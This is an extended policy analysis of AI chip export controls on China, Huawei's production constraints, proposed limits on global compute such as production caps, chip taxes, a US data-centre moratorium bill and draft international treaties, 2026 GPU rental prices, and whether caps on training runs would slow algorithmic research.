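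The controls have also changed which chip is better value in China. Huawei's Ascend 950DT does about 2,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second, and Nvidia's B300 does about 13,500 trillion. By September, the 950DT's list price had risen to more than 250,000 yuan, or about $37,000, according to a Reuters report relayed by CNews (2026). At the $40,000 that Epoch AI assumes for a B300 outside China, the B300 does about six times as much arithmetic per dollar as the 950DT. At the price of a B300 in China in October, about $350,000, it does less per dollar than the 950DT.

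But more spending doesn't necessarily produce more chips. The same Reuters report found that Chinese chipmakers had raised prices by 20 to 50% in two months because memory was scarce. The price of Huawei's older 910C rose from about 90,000 yuan at the start of the year to over 110,000. If the factories can't make more chips, the money Tencent and the others are moving will mostly raise prices again. Reuters' sources said in December that Chinese production couldn't keep up with demand, and three of them expected total AI investment by Chinese cloud companies to slow. One source expected Tencent's overall spending to fall in 2027, so the company probably won't make up for all the Nvidia chips it can't get.

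### Why controls on inputs are different

A ban on finished chips raises prices in the target country, which makes producing chips there more profitable. Controls on factory equipment, foundry services (making chips that other companies design) and high-bandwidth memory limit how many chips local companies can make in response.

Controls on chipmaking inputs don't necessarily reduce the world's chip supply by much. Other customers can use the TSMC wafers and Korean memory that Huawei can't buy, and both were sold out in 2026. By Epoch AI's estimate, Nvidia's 2026 chips have 2.7 times as much processing power per gigabyte of memory as Huawei's, so a memory stack that goes to Nvidia instead of Huawei may even increase the world's total computing power.

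#### Factory equipment

The most advanced lithography machines print circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and export controls keep them out of China. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, uses older machines and splits each fine pattern into several coarser exposures. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* compares this to overlaying stencils. SMIC reached the 7nm generation this way in 2022, which many experts had thought impossible.

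The extra exposures slow production and raise costs. According to a 2026 commentary from the Asia Society, SMIC's 5nm-class process costs 40 to 50% more than TSMC's, and the share of its chips that work is reportedly about a third of TSMC's. SMIC's best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with about 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin.

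Faults are especially costly for large AI processors, because one fault can ruin the whole die. If faults are spread evenly over a wafer,

share of working dies = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of faults per square millimetre and A is the area of the die. Epoch AI gives the example of a phone chip of 137 square millimetres, 70% of which work. At the same fault rate, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre AI processors would work.

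Huawei has responded with smaller dies. The 910C has two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, and the 950 has two of about 400. At the fault rate in the example, the share of working dies would rise from 18% to 35%. Each wafer would produce about 3.3 times as many working dies, partly because more smaller dies fit on it. But each 950 has 40% less silicon for calculation than a 910C. On 8-bit arithmetic, it is about half as fast as Nvidia's H100 from 2022.

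Production is also slow. JP Morgan's analysts estimate that it takes about eight months to get from starting a wafer at SMIC to a finished module, compared with the usual three months for a GPU.

Equipment controls have not stopped SMIC from expanding. In 2025, SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimated SMIC's capacity for 7nm and better at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of that year, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. It expected SMIC to have enough capacity for Huawei's AI processors by the end of 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports a plan to increase capacity fivefold in two years, to 100,000 wafers a month. That implies a starting point of 20,000, less than half of SemiAnalysis' 45,000.

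#### Foundry services

Chinese designers could avoid SMIC's problems if TSMC made their chips. Huawei's illegal purchases from TSMC gave it a stockpile of about 2.9 million processor dies. According to The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*, SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and would ship 805,000 in 2025, but much of this production used dies from the TSMC stockpile. The shipment figures therefore overstate how many of these chips Chinese factories could make.

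The November 2026 rule closed a legal route that smaller designers had used. TSMC then decided to halt affected orders from Chinese designers at 16nm and below unless the designers had an American licence, according to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). Most of these designers can now use only TSMC's 28nm and 40nm processes, without high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging.

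Controls on foundries reduce chip supply much faster than controls on chipmaking equipment, because a foundry can stop an order in days. About a million of China's AI chips in 2026 came from foreign factories. Much of that supply could disappear in 2027 unless BIS grants licences, and SMIC would struggle to replace it that year.

#### High-bandwidth memory

Memory was Huawei's tightest limit in 2026. Chinese companies had collected more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before the United States restricted them in December 2024. Epoch AI expects this stock to run out in 2026. It estimates Huawei's production for the year from the memory available:

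| Memory | Ascend chips in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slower memory instead of HBM | 750,000 |
| Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Foreign HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

The smuggling figures are largely guesswork, based on unusually high revenue at two companies that distribute Samsung's memory. The figure for Chinese HBM may be too high. *China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026) found in late November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume, and that Huawei was shipping memory under its own name without saying who made it.

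Huawei has kept up production partly by making a less versatile chip, the 950PR, which accounts for half of the estimated output and is not affected by the HBM control. Its memory moves data at 1.6 terabytes a second, compared with 4 for the 950DT. That is fast enough for processing a user's request but makes the chip slow at generating the answer.

China's biggest memory maker, CXMT, is expanding its HBM production. SemiAnalysis expects the number of wafers it starts for HBM to grow from 30,000 a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 two years later. With only Chinese HBM, Epoch AI estimates, Huawei could make the equivalent of about a million H100s in 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI divides the gap into two parts:

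Nvidia's output ÷ Huawei's output = ratio of usable HBM × ratio of processing power per gigabyte

Multiplying the memory gap by the gap in processing power per gigabyte gives a total gap of about 200 times (73 × 2.7) for 2026, counting only Chinese HBM, and about 100 times (11 × 9) for 2028. The memory gap shrinks as CXMT expands, but the gap in processing power per gigabyte grows because Nvidia can use better manufacturing processes. The HBM control therefore has its largest effect now, and the lithography control becomes more important later.

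Smuggling could change the result for 2028, but only at a very large scale. Even with ten times as much smuggled high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as Chinese-made HBM, Huawei would make only about 11% as much compute as Nvidia. The smuggled memory would cost over $40 billion.

By 2030, China could add substantially to world supply in absolute terms. In Epoch AI's optimistic case, Chinese memory makers increase HBM production 18-fold from the end of 2026 and Huawei makes the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030. That is less than a fifth of Epoch AI's estimate of Nvidia's production in 2028, but more than half of what Nvidia will make in 2026.

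### Do chip bans speed up Chinese self-sufficiency?

Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) argues that the harder it is for China to get American chips, the more it will invest in its own. Huawei sells phones and network equipment in many countries, so a better Huawei AI chip could win customers outside China. The article recommends selling China capable chips, though not the best ones, to weaken its incentive to develop its own. ITIF agrees that bans give Chinese companies both a motive to make AI chips and a market for them.

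Defenders of the controls reply that Beijing wanted its own chip industry long before the bans. The Asia Society commentary dates the effort to 2014 and says China has spent hundreds of billions of dollars on it. ITIF's own figures partly support this. China set up national chip funds of 139 billion yuan in 2014 and 204 billion in 2019, before the October 2022 controls. But the largest fund, 344 billion yuan, came in 2024. Beijing might have followed this policy anyway, or the bans might have made it more urgent, and the figures are consistent with both.

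Early predictions by defenders of the restrictions have been more accurate than those by critics. ITIF reported that analysts expected Huawei's 910C to match Nvidia's H100. According to McGuire, DeepSeek's researchers found it about 60% as good. A teardown of one 910C found processor dies from TSMC and Korean memory. McGuire assumed that Huawei would make one million AI chips in 2026, or two million in an "aggressive" case. Epoch AI later estimated 1.5 million, halfway between the two. McGuire expected Huawei to produce under 3% as much computing power as Nvidia in the main case and about 4% in the aggressive one. Epoch AI estimated just under 4%.

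ITIF also supports the controls on factory equipment, because it is "much easier to control the fishing rod than the fish". The disagreement is over whether banning finished chips as well makes China's chip industry grow faster than it would under the equipment controls alone.

For the next two years or so, the chip bans probably won't lead Huawei to make more chips. Huawei can sell every chip it makes, and buyers would still want more if some Nvidia chips were available, so the bans mainly raise the price it can charge. Memory supply and processor yields determine how many chips it can make. Critics who argue that the bans will increase Chinese production have a stronger case over a longer period, because higher prices and guaranteed customers give Chinese companies money for new factories and for research on their own lithography machines. CSIS reported in 2025 that Huawei was testing an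 EUV prototype and hoped for volume production by 2027, while Epoch AI doubts that Chinese EUV machines will be ready before 2031. If they arrive early, the equipment controls will matter much less, and any extra investment that the chip bans caused will have a larger effect.

Beijing's policy makes it hard to measure how much the American bans helped Chinese chipmakers. Chinese officials discouraged purchases of the H20 and H200 when Washington allowed their sale, so Chinese chipmakers would have gained customers even under looser American rules. A Morningstar analyst quoted in The Business Times thought that Huang, by arguing for sales to China, had alerted Beijing to the danger of depending on Nvidia.

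Several kinds of data would help to settle the dispute:

- The dates of Chinese orders for factory equipment. If orders rose after the H20 ban of April 2025 and fell when sales resumed, the bans were probably driving investment. Steady growth through both would support the defenders.
- Output and prices together. If prices for Chinese chips keep rising while output hardly changes, shortages of inputs are limiting production, and the bans are adding few chips.
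- Regular teardowns of Chinese AI chips, to show how many have processors and memory made entirely in China.
- Progress at different stages of manufacturing. According to Epoch AI, the controls cover few of the machines for bonding chips together but restrict advanced lithography. If Chinese companies caught up in bonding but not in lithography, this would suggest that the equipment controls were working.

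Sales data already point to heavier Chinese investment in bonding. China's share of sales at Besi, a Dutch maker of chip-bonding machines, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the last quarter. But Besi's total orders more than doubled in a year, so demand was growing outside China too. The rise in China's share alone doesn't show whether Chinese companies were responding to the bans.

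## Measures that would reduce the world's supply

Under export controls, manufacturers can still sell the same chips or memory to other buyers. A government that wanted less compute for everyone would have to limit how many chips factories make, or how many chips data centres install and run. Such limits are mainly proposals, in a bill before the US Congress and in several draft treaties.

| Measure | What it would limit | Who would have to agree | When it would take effect |
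|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on chip production | Chips, wafers, memory or packaging per year | Taiwan, or South Korea and the US for memory | Within months |
| Halt to new factories | Future production capacity | Taiwan, South Korea, the US and China, or the Netherlands through ASML | After 2 to 5 years |
| Halt to new chip generations | The speed of each new chip | The US, home to most designers, and China | Gradually, from the next launch |
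| Tax on every chip | The profit from making chips | The same countries as for a cap | Mostly after the first year |
| Limit on data centres | The chips that can run | Each country separately, above all the US | As planned sites fail to open |
| International agreement | Any of these | The US and China, then most other countries | Depends on its terms |

### Cutting production

A finished chip needs wafers, memory and packaging, so capping the supply of any one of them can limit the number of chips. Taiwan could impose such a cap almost alone, because TSMC dominates advanced chipmaking. The cap would not cover Chinese factories, but they still produce far less computing power than the factories that supply Nvidia. It would have to be set in wafers or processing power, since a limit on the number of chips would encourage designers to make each chip bigger.

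A voluntary cut is much less likely. The online forum post *What if we stopped making GPUs for a bit?* suggests a 95% drop in production for a few years, if the heads of TSMC, Nvidia and AMD could be persuaded to act against their business interests. The post's guess is that this might gain a few months or a year. A commenter replied that Nvidia would have to stop functioning as a business, and that any company that refused to join would benefit massively. An agreement among competitors to cut output would also normally break American competition law.

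A halt to new factories would take years to bring output below its planned level, because existing factories would keep running. In the meantime, chipmakers could move capacity from phone chips to AI chips.

The forum post also suggests stopping GPUs from getting faster for a few years. Chipmakers could still make any number of chips, but only of existing designs. At the pace Del Sozzo and colleagues measured, a new chip is about 4.3 times as fast as one from three years earlier, so after a three-year freeze, new chips would have less than a quarter of the speed they would otherwise have had. Developers could make up some of the difference by buying more chips, if they had the electricity to run them.

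### Taxing chips

A tax would reduce supply by making it less profitable to build factories. In the earlier example, where producers have several years to adjust, a tax of about 6.7 on each chip would cut output from 100 chips to 85. Buyers would pay 35, as they would under a production cap of 85, but the extra money would go to the government instead of the sellers. In the first year, the tax would hardly reduce output.

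Such a tax would be easiest to collect at TSMC or the packaging companies, where production is concentrated. If only the United States taxed chips, and only those installed there, cloud companies could avoid the tax by building in other countries. The tax would need to rise with a chip's processing power. A flat $5,000 would add an eighth to the price of a $40,000 B300 but a much larger share to the price of a weaker, cheaper chip, so it would push buyers towards the most powerful models.

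The United States already taxes some chips, charging 25% on H200s sold to China, but the tax applies only to exports, so it mostly affects who gets the chips.

### Stopping data-centre construction

The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez now before the U.S. Congress, would forbid anyone to start or continue building an AI data centre in the United States. The country has most of the world's AI compute.

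The bill covers any data centre that develops or runs AI models "at scale", and any site above 20 megawatts that has very high-power server racks or liquid cooling. Twenty megawatts can run about 9,600 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, by the conversion in SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026).

Upgrades to existing data centres would also be illegal. Otherwise, companies could replace old chips with new ones in the same building. If a new chip did twice as much work with the same electricity, replacing every chip would double a site's compute without any new connection to the grid. The bill doesn't define an upgrade, but it counts server racks as part of a data centre, so installing new servers might well qualify. A local refusal to connect new data centres to the grid wouldn't prevent such replacements.

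The moratorium would last until Congress passed laws that met a long list of conditions. These include federal approval of AI products before release, protection against job losses, and a say for local communities over new data centres. One of those laws would also have to end the moratorium explicitly.

The bill would also ban American companies from sending chips or computers for large-scale AI work to countries without comparable laws, including through re-exports from one foreign country to another. A moratorium alone would mostly move construction abroad. Together, the two measures would leave few legal destinations for chips under American control, so the large cloud companies would have little reason to order more. The bill does not limit TSMC's output, but TSMC would probably cut AI chip production for lack of buyers.

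Oddly, the ban would allow a foreign country with comparable laws on AI products, jobs and data centres to keep importing chips while construction in the United States was still halted.

When Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez announced the bill in March 2026, most lawmakers in both parties rejected the idea, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawmakers push a bill to impose an AI data center moratorium* (2026). Senator John Fetterman, a Democrat, said he would not help "hand the lead in AI to China". The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, warned of slower internet services and the loss of hundreds of thousands of jobs. A House version followed in June and went to committee, according to LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

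The bill's prospects improved a little in November, when Democrats won both houses of Congress after a campaign in which data centres were a major issue. On 17 November a group of current and incoming House Democrats called on Congress to pass it, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). They included Jim McGovern, the top Democrat on the House Rules Committee. But supporters will have to reintroduce the bill when the new Congress meets in January 2027, and President Trump, whose administration wants more data centres, could veto it.

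### Draft treaties

The most detailed draft agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The two countries would be the first members of an executive council, and a technical body would carry out inspections.

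Every member country would have to move all clusters with more computing power than 16 H100s into declared facilities within 120 days. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) gives the same threshold. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many.

The draft doesn't cut chip production by default. Scher and colleagues want production to continue because they see large benefits in running existing AI models. They would reduce the supply of compute in three situations:

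- Inspectors cannot track a factory's output. The factory would have to stop making AI chips until they could.
- The executive council sets a yearly limit on production. The limit would leave room to replace old chips and expand modestly, but not to build up a stockpile.
- Inspectors cannot tell what a data centre's chips are doing. The owner would have to switch them off.

They also discuss a ban on all new AI chips, in case tracking turned out to be impossible.

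The rules would be stricter for chipmaking equipment than for chips. Members could normally sell chips to one another, but the whole council would have to approve each sale of equipment. Scher and colleagues reason that chips last only a few years, while a country that left the agreement could keep getting chips from a factory for many years. Members normally could not sell chips or equipment to non-members.

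Other drafts limit the use of chips more than their production. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes that the United States, China and any other country with advanced chip factories agree on limits to computation. An international agency could lower the limits as algorithms improved. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) borrows principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

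All of these measures need broad agreement. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. They estimate that if both countries paused without worldwide enforcement, it might take a couple of years for someone else to catch up. They acknowledge that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to sign an agreement.

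Governments would also want to check each other's compliance, and for now a complete halt to chip production would be easier to verify than a limit on how people use their chips. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 technical methods and finds that the ones a treaty needs most are the least developed. Meters inside chips to count calculations would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and then about 4 more years to spread widely. Electricity use can already reveal large computing sites, and other researchers have proposed monitoring it to confirm that a chip factory has shut down.

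### How much production would have to fall

Suppose the world's data centres hold 100 units of compute and factories make 130 more in a year. If no chips wear out, the stock reaches 230 by the end of the year. If production is cut in half, the stock reaches 165, so compute still grows by 65%.

The cut has a larger effect if it stays in place. At 65 units a year, the stock reaches 230 after two years, one year later than it would have without the limit. An unrestricted stock would have reached 529 by then, assuming production kept growing as fast as the stock.

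A complete halt keeps the stock at 100 until chips wear out or their owners retire them. Companies disagree about how long that takes. *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, describes a dispute between those who expect a useful life of about three years and those who expect longer. Six years is another common assumption. The table shows the stock after one year if a sixth or a third of the original chips go out of use.

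| Production in the year | No chips retire | A sixth retire | A third retire |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 (no limit) | 230 | 213 | 197 |
| 65 (half) | 165 | 148 | 132 |
| 6.5 (a 95% cut) | 107 | 90 | 73 |
| 0 (complete halt) | 100 | 83 | 67 |

A government would have to cut production by 87% just to stop compute from growing if a sixth of the chips retire each year, or by 74% if a third do. If production stopped completely, about 40% of the initial stock would remain after five years in the first case and about 13% in the second.

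The real decline would probably start more slowly, because most of the chips are new. If the stock had been growing at the rate in the example, more than half of it would be less than a year old. If every chip lasted exactly six years, 92 units would remain three years after a halt and about 57 after five years, and the rest would be gone by the end of the sixth.

Owners could also keep chips for longer. They often retire a working chip because a newer one does more with the same electricity, and in a halt there would be no newer one to buy. SemiAnalysis reported in early 2026 that, even without a halt, some customers were renewing H100 contracts for four more years at the rates they had agreed to two or three years earlier.

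### Rents during the 2026 shortage

Rents rose steeply during the shortage, but the published figures cover different parts of the market. SemiAnalysis surveys more than a hundred companies about one-year contracts. iXBT's figures come from the data company Silicon Data. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports an analysis by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which used figures from another data company, Ornn. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026) gives the cloud company Nebius's list prices. The B300 index is the Liquid Compute index mentioned earlier.

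| Chip | Kind of price | Start | End | Rise | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | One-year contract | $1.70, October 2025 | $2.35, March 2026 | 38% | SemiAnalysis |
| B200 | Silicon Data | just under $5, January 2026 | $5.50 to $5.80, August 2026 | 10 to 20% | *Какая амортизация GPU?* |
| H200 | Ornn | January 2026 | October 2026 | 160% | Asianet Newsable |
| B200 | Ornn | January 2026 | October 2026 | 120% | Asianet Newsable |
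| H100 | Ornn | January 2026 | October 2026 | 35% | Asianet Newsable |
| B300 | Liquid Compute index | $4.55, November 2025 | $7.72, October 2026 | 70% | The Business Times |
| H200 | Nebius list price | $4.50, September 2026 | $5.40, October 2026 | 20% | Asianet Newsable |
| B300 | Nebius list price | $7.85, September 2026 | $9.50, October 2026 | 21% | Asianet Newsable |

The Ornn figures are uncertain. *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), also on iXBT, reports rises since January of 143% for the H200, 111% for the B200 and 54% for the H100. These may be a different measure from the same analysis, which compared actual rents with the rents expected if chips lost value evenly over six years. In both sets of figures, H200 and B200 rents more than doubled.

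Rents rose unevenly. At one point in the first quarter, H100 and B200 rents in Ornn's data were about 23% below their January level, while one-year contracts were becoming more expensive. Advertised prices can also be well above what customers pay. In mid-October, an index of H100 deals was at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

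#### Demand or supply?

Rents rose mainly because demand rose. Nvidia sold more chips in 2026 than in 2025, and if demand had stayed the same, the extra chips would have lowered rents. SemiAnalysis points to AI agents (programs that do long tasks on their own), image and video generation, and the popularity of Anthropic's Claude Code. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to over $30 billion in a single quarter. Tunguz (2026), an investor's blog, notes that the gap between B200 and H200 rents had widened since OpenAI released a new coding model in February, which is consistent with new models raising demand for the newest chips.

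Supply problems made the shortage worse. According to SemiAnalysis, memory prices jumped in January and server makers raised their prices by more than their costs had risen, so some cloud companies delayed or abandoned new clusters. Customers who already had chips also refused to give them up.

None of these sources estimates how much of the rise came from demand and how much from supply, and the question has no single answer. In the earlier example, 100 chips sell for 30 each. If buyers come to want 90 more chips at every price while output rises to 130, the price rises to 50. Without the extra chips it would have been 60. Without the extra demand it would have fallen to 20, so it's true that the rise came from demand. But the price would also have stayed at 30 if the industry had made 190 chips, so it's equally true that the rise came from a lack of supply.

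The example also shows why we can't infer the effects of a deliberate cut from the events of 2026. With the original demand, a government could raise the price to the same 50 by cutting output to 40 chips. An observer who saw only the price could not tell whether AI developers had 130 chips or 40.

Buyers would also behave differently if they expected a limit to last. They might hoard chips or spend more on methods that need less compute. In 2026 they expected more chips to arrive, and many signed contracts to get them. We can infer little from rents about how much their behavior would change, particularly since most compute is under long contracts or belongs to the companies that use it.

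SemiAnalysis claims that businesses get 5 to 10 times as much value from AI tools as they spend on them. If that is roughly right, a moderate cut in production would raise chip rents a lot before many customers stopped renting. The estimate may be too high, because SemiAnalysis helps AI companies find chips to rent and uses these tools enthusiastically.

### Would a limit cause a jump later?

Many critics of a pause in AI development worry that AI would advance in a sudden jump when the pause ended, which might be more dangerous than the steady progress it had interrupted. During the pause, factories could keep making chips, investors could save money and researchers could find better methods. A developer could then use all of these at once. People often call these unused resources an overhang.

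Defenders of a pause reply that chips and money don't accumulate by themselves. Nvidia designs new chips and TSMC builds factories because they expect AI developers to buy the chips. If a long pause removed those customers, the companies would invest less, and fewer chips would be available when it ended. Critics answer that Nvidia also sells chips for games, and that demand for existing AI models would keep growing even if nobody could train larger ones.

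The argument depends heavily on the kind of limit. In the earlier example, the stock is 100 units and factories can make 130 a year. Here we also assume that a limit lasts for two years.

| Limit for two years | Compute in use when it ends | Idle compute | Possible jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production capped at 65 a year | 230 | 0 | None at once |
| Use capped at 100, production continues | 100 | 260 | 3.6 times |
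| Use capped at 100, orders fall by 80% | 100 | 52 | about 1.5 times |

Under a production cap, developers use every chip as it arrives, so none pile up. When the cap ends, factories can add only 130 units over the next year, so a developer with large savings would mostly bid up the price. Factory capacity is the main thing that could build up. If chipmakers kept idle production lines in working order, output could recover within months, whereas building new factories would take years. This is probably the best reason to combine a production cap with limits on factories, as Scher and colleagues do through their rules on equipment.

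The objection is stronger against a cap on use, and the reply about investment matters most here. If the cap applied to all AI work, few companies would buy chips they couldn't run, and production would fall sharply. If it applied only to large training runs, developers could still use new chips to serve customers and for other research. At the high rents of October 2026, revenue from serving customers would pay for many of the chips no longer needed for training. Developers could move those chips back to training when the cap ended.

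The H200s for China are a small test. Nvidia reportedly stopped making them while Beijing held up imports, as predicted in the reply. But Nvidia could use that capacity for other customers, which it couldn't do under a worldwide limit. Some H200s were also stranded in Hong Kong, so chips can pile up even when the manufacturer cuts production.

New ideas are harder to limit than chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by two-thirds each year. At that rate, two years of research would make the same chips nine times as effective. Under a production cap, developers could use each improvement as soon as they found it, so progress would continue without a jump. If large training runs were illegal, developers would have to save the improvements for later, when using them all at once could cause a jump. MIRI's draft therefore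 restricts some AI research as well as computing power.

Governments could avoid much of the jump by raising a limit slowly, but only if the agreement lasted long enough. If a country suddenly left the agreement, it could use whatever chips were on its territory. Scher and colleagues estimate that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if existing chips and the whole supply chain had been dismantled. They chose to keep both, under inspection, so that people could keep using today's AI, and they accept that this would give other countries less time to respond if one left.

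## Why limits on large training runs may leave research untouched

A cap on the size of training runs would still allow small experiments, and researchers may find most of their better methods through these. Regulators would usually set the cap in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps in AI.

### The argument from small experiments

*Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now*, a June 2023 post by johnswentworth on the forum LessWrong, compares progress from better methods with progress from more compute. In 2020, OpenAI researchers had trained image-recognition models from different years until each matched AlexNet, the leading model of 2012. The compute needed fell 44-fold in about seven years, halving roughly every 16 months. An estimate from late 2022 put the halving time at about nine months, slightly shorter than the roughly ten months it took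 for the compute used in the largest training runs to double.

For language models, the title now looks wrong. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) cites estimates that training compute doubled about every six months (4.1-fold growth a year), while better methods took eight months to double efficiency. But the argument about GPU restrictions depends on what kind of experiments lead to better methods, not on which of these rates is faster.

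In the comments, johnswentworth argued that improving AI software takes many relatively small runs rather than one big one, and that GPU restrictions "as typically envisioned" would not block small runs. Another user asked whether a tax on new hardware, set high enough to cancel out every improvement in performance, would slow the small runs too. johnswentworth agreed that it would, and that measures to raise prices or reduce supply could work in general, but said most GPU proposals were not of this kind.

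In a related LessWrong discussion, *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, one participant gave a rough estimate that indefinitely stopping all training runs beyond the current size would at best about double the time until very capable AI arrived. Another expected a longer delay, because large experiments probably help researchers find new methods. The reply was that past discoveries, such as more efficient versions of the transformer (the design behind today's language models), seemed to have come mostly from small experiments.

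### A laboratory's budget

Suppose a laboratory can afford 100 units of compute a year. It spends 30 on one large training run and 70 on experiments that need one unit each. If the government caps every run at 10 units, the laboratory can train a smaller model and use the other 90 units for experiments. If the price of compute doubles instead, it can afford only 50 units in total.

| Case | Largest run | Experiments | Total |
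|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Runs capped at 10 | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Price doubles | 15 | 35 | 50 |
| Price doubles, but the laboratory already owns 60 units | 24 | 56 | 80 |
| Price doubles and runs capped at 10 | 10 | 40 | 50 |

The table's figures are for a laboratory that keeps the same balance between the large run and experiments, except where there is a cap. Even if the laboratory gave up the large run when prices rose, it would have only 50 units for experiments, and if it kept the full 30-unit run, it would have only 20.

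The cap frees enough chips for 20 extra experiments, though the laboratory might use those chips to serve customers instead. A smaller model might also earn less money, but under the cap the laboratory would have to cut its experiments below the original 70 only if its total budget fell below 80 units.

If all laboratories had to obey the cap, they would have less reason to buy chips, so chip rental prices might fall. Universities and start-ups, whose runs are well below the limit, could then afford more experiments.

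This argument assumes that each experiment fits under the cap. If the laboratory spent 20 of its 70 experimental units on two trials of 10 units each, a cap of 5 units would rule out both. A very low cap could therefore slow research directly, but one close to the size of today's largest runs would hardly affect it.

### How cheap hardware helps discovery

Some commenters thought that the post underestimated the importance of hardware. One cited AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, whose developers reportedly tried about 17 configurations before one worked. If each attempt had cost twice as much, they might not have run the experiment at all. In the budget example, a doubled price would have this effect, but a cap on the size of training runs would have it only if a single attempt exceeded the limit.

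Another commenter objected to the AlexNet comparison itself. Running old and new methods on the same hardware shows how much compute the new method saves, but not how much compute people used to find it. The commenter gave three reasons why expensive hardware would have prevented many of the discoveries:

- Researchers short of compute spend their time on small manual adjustments that have no lasting value.
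- They can't afford the trial and error that leads to a successful method, most of which never appears in the published paper.
- They can test a good idea only at a small scale, so the results convince nobody and other researchers ignore it.

The same commenter imagined that GPUs had stopped improving in 2011, when a new Nvidia card had 3 gigabytes of memory. If better hardware accounted for only half of AI progress, twelve years of research on those cards should have produced about six years' worth of progress. Researchers using 2011 GPUs would then have built a program able to beat every Go professional in around 2023, and later something like GPT-4, which the commenter found absurd.

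The thought experiment relies on intuition, but it makes a good case that a long freeze in hardware would slow research by much more than the AlexNet comparison suggests. Researchers under a cap could still buy better and cheaper chips every year, so it doesn't refute johnswentworth's point about caps. Both commenters could be right, since one is discussing chip prices and the other the size of runs.

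### How much compute new methods have needed

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) measured how much compute researchers used to develop new methods. He catalogued 36 innovations in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and their predecessors. For each innovation, he added up the compute used by every model trained for the original paper. Where possible, he also recorded the speed of the hardware.

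Barnett found that about half of the algorithmic innovations he studied would have been possible with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. About half would also have been possible on eight H100 GPUs. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

His list allows the same test at other limits. The counts below separate the innovations of 2024 from the earlier ones.

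| Limit on compute per innovation | Possible, 2014–2023 (of 28) | Possible, 2024 (of 8) |
|---|---|---|
| 10^21 FLOP | 18 | 0 |
| 10^22 FLOP | 23 | 1 |
| 10^23 FLOP | 26 | 3 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 28 | 8 |

According to Barnett's figures, the largest training runs of 2025 used roughly 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. Even a cap of 10^24 FLOP would have allowed all 36 innovations. For any cap near the current frontier, this supports johnswentworth's argument. A cap on single runs would restrict research even less, because Barnett adds up the compute for all the experiments behind each innovation.

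However, under a very low cap of 10^22 FLOP, researchers could have developed 23 of the 28 innovations from before 2024 but only one of the eight from 2024. Excluding innovations that needed almost no computation, the compute used per innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that trend continues, Barnett expects the median compute per innovation to reach 10^24 FLOP in 2028, and says a cap at that level might then slow progress.

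Researchers may have used more compute than they needed. Large companies may test a method on big models because they can, and with fewer chips they might run smaller trials or stop unpromising ones sooner. On the other hand, Barnett could count only reported experiments. He left out failed attempts that never reached a paper and later tests of whether a method still worked in much larger models. He also had no data on the private methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

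#### Methods that need many chips for a short time

Nine of the 36 innovations required almost no computation in total. Most of the nine do the same mathematics more efficiently, so their inventors didn't have to train a whole model to check that it would be as good. But they often needed a lot of hardware for a brief test. For example, PTD-P, a technique for spreading a model over many GPUs, was tested on chips with the combined speed of about 480 H100s.

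A cap on training compute would not stop such tests, but a limit on how many chips each laboratory may own, or a severe shortage, could. Barnett's result for eight H100s is less certain than his result for GPT-2, because only 23 of the 36 papers gave enough detail about hardware, and none of the papers on the eight innovations from 2024 did.

#### What a higher chip price would do

Operations per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so the cost of developing a typical innovation roughly doubled each year (2.5 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 1.9). Doubling the price of chips would therefore raise that cost about as much as one more year of the existing trend.

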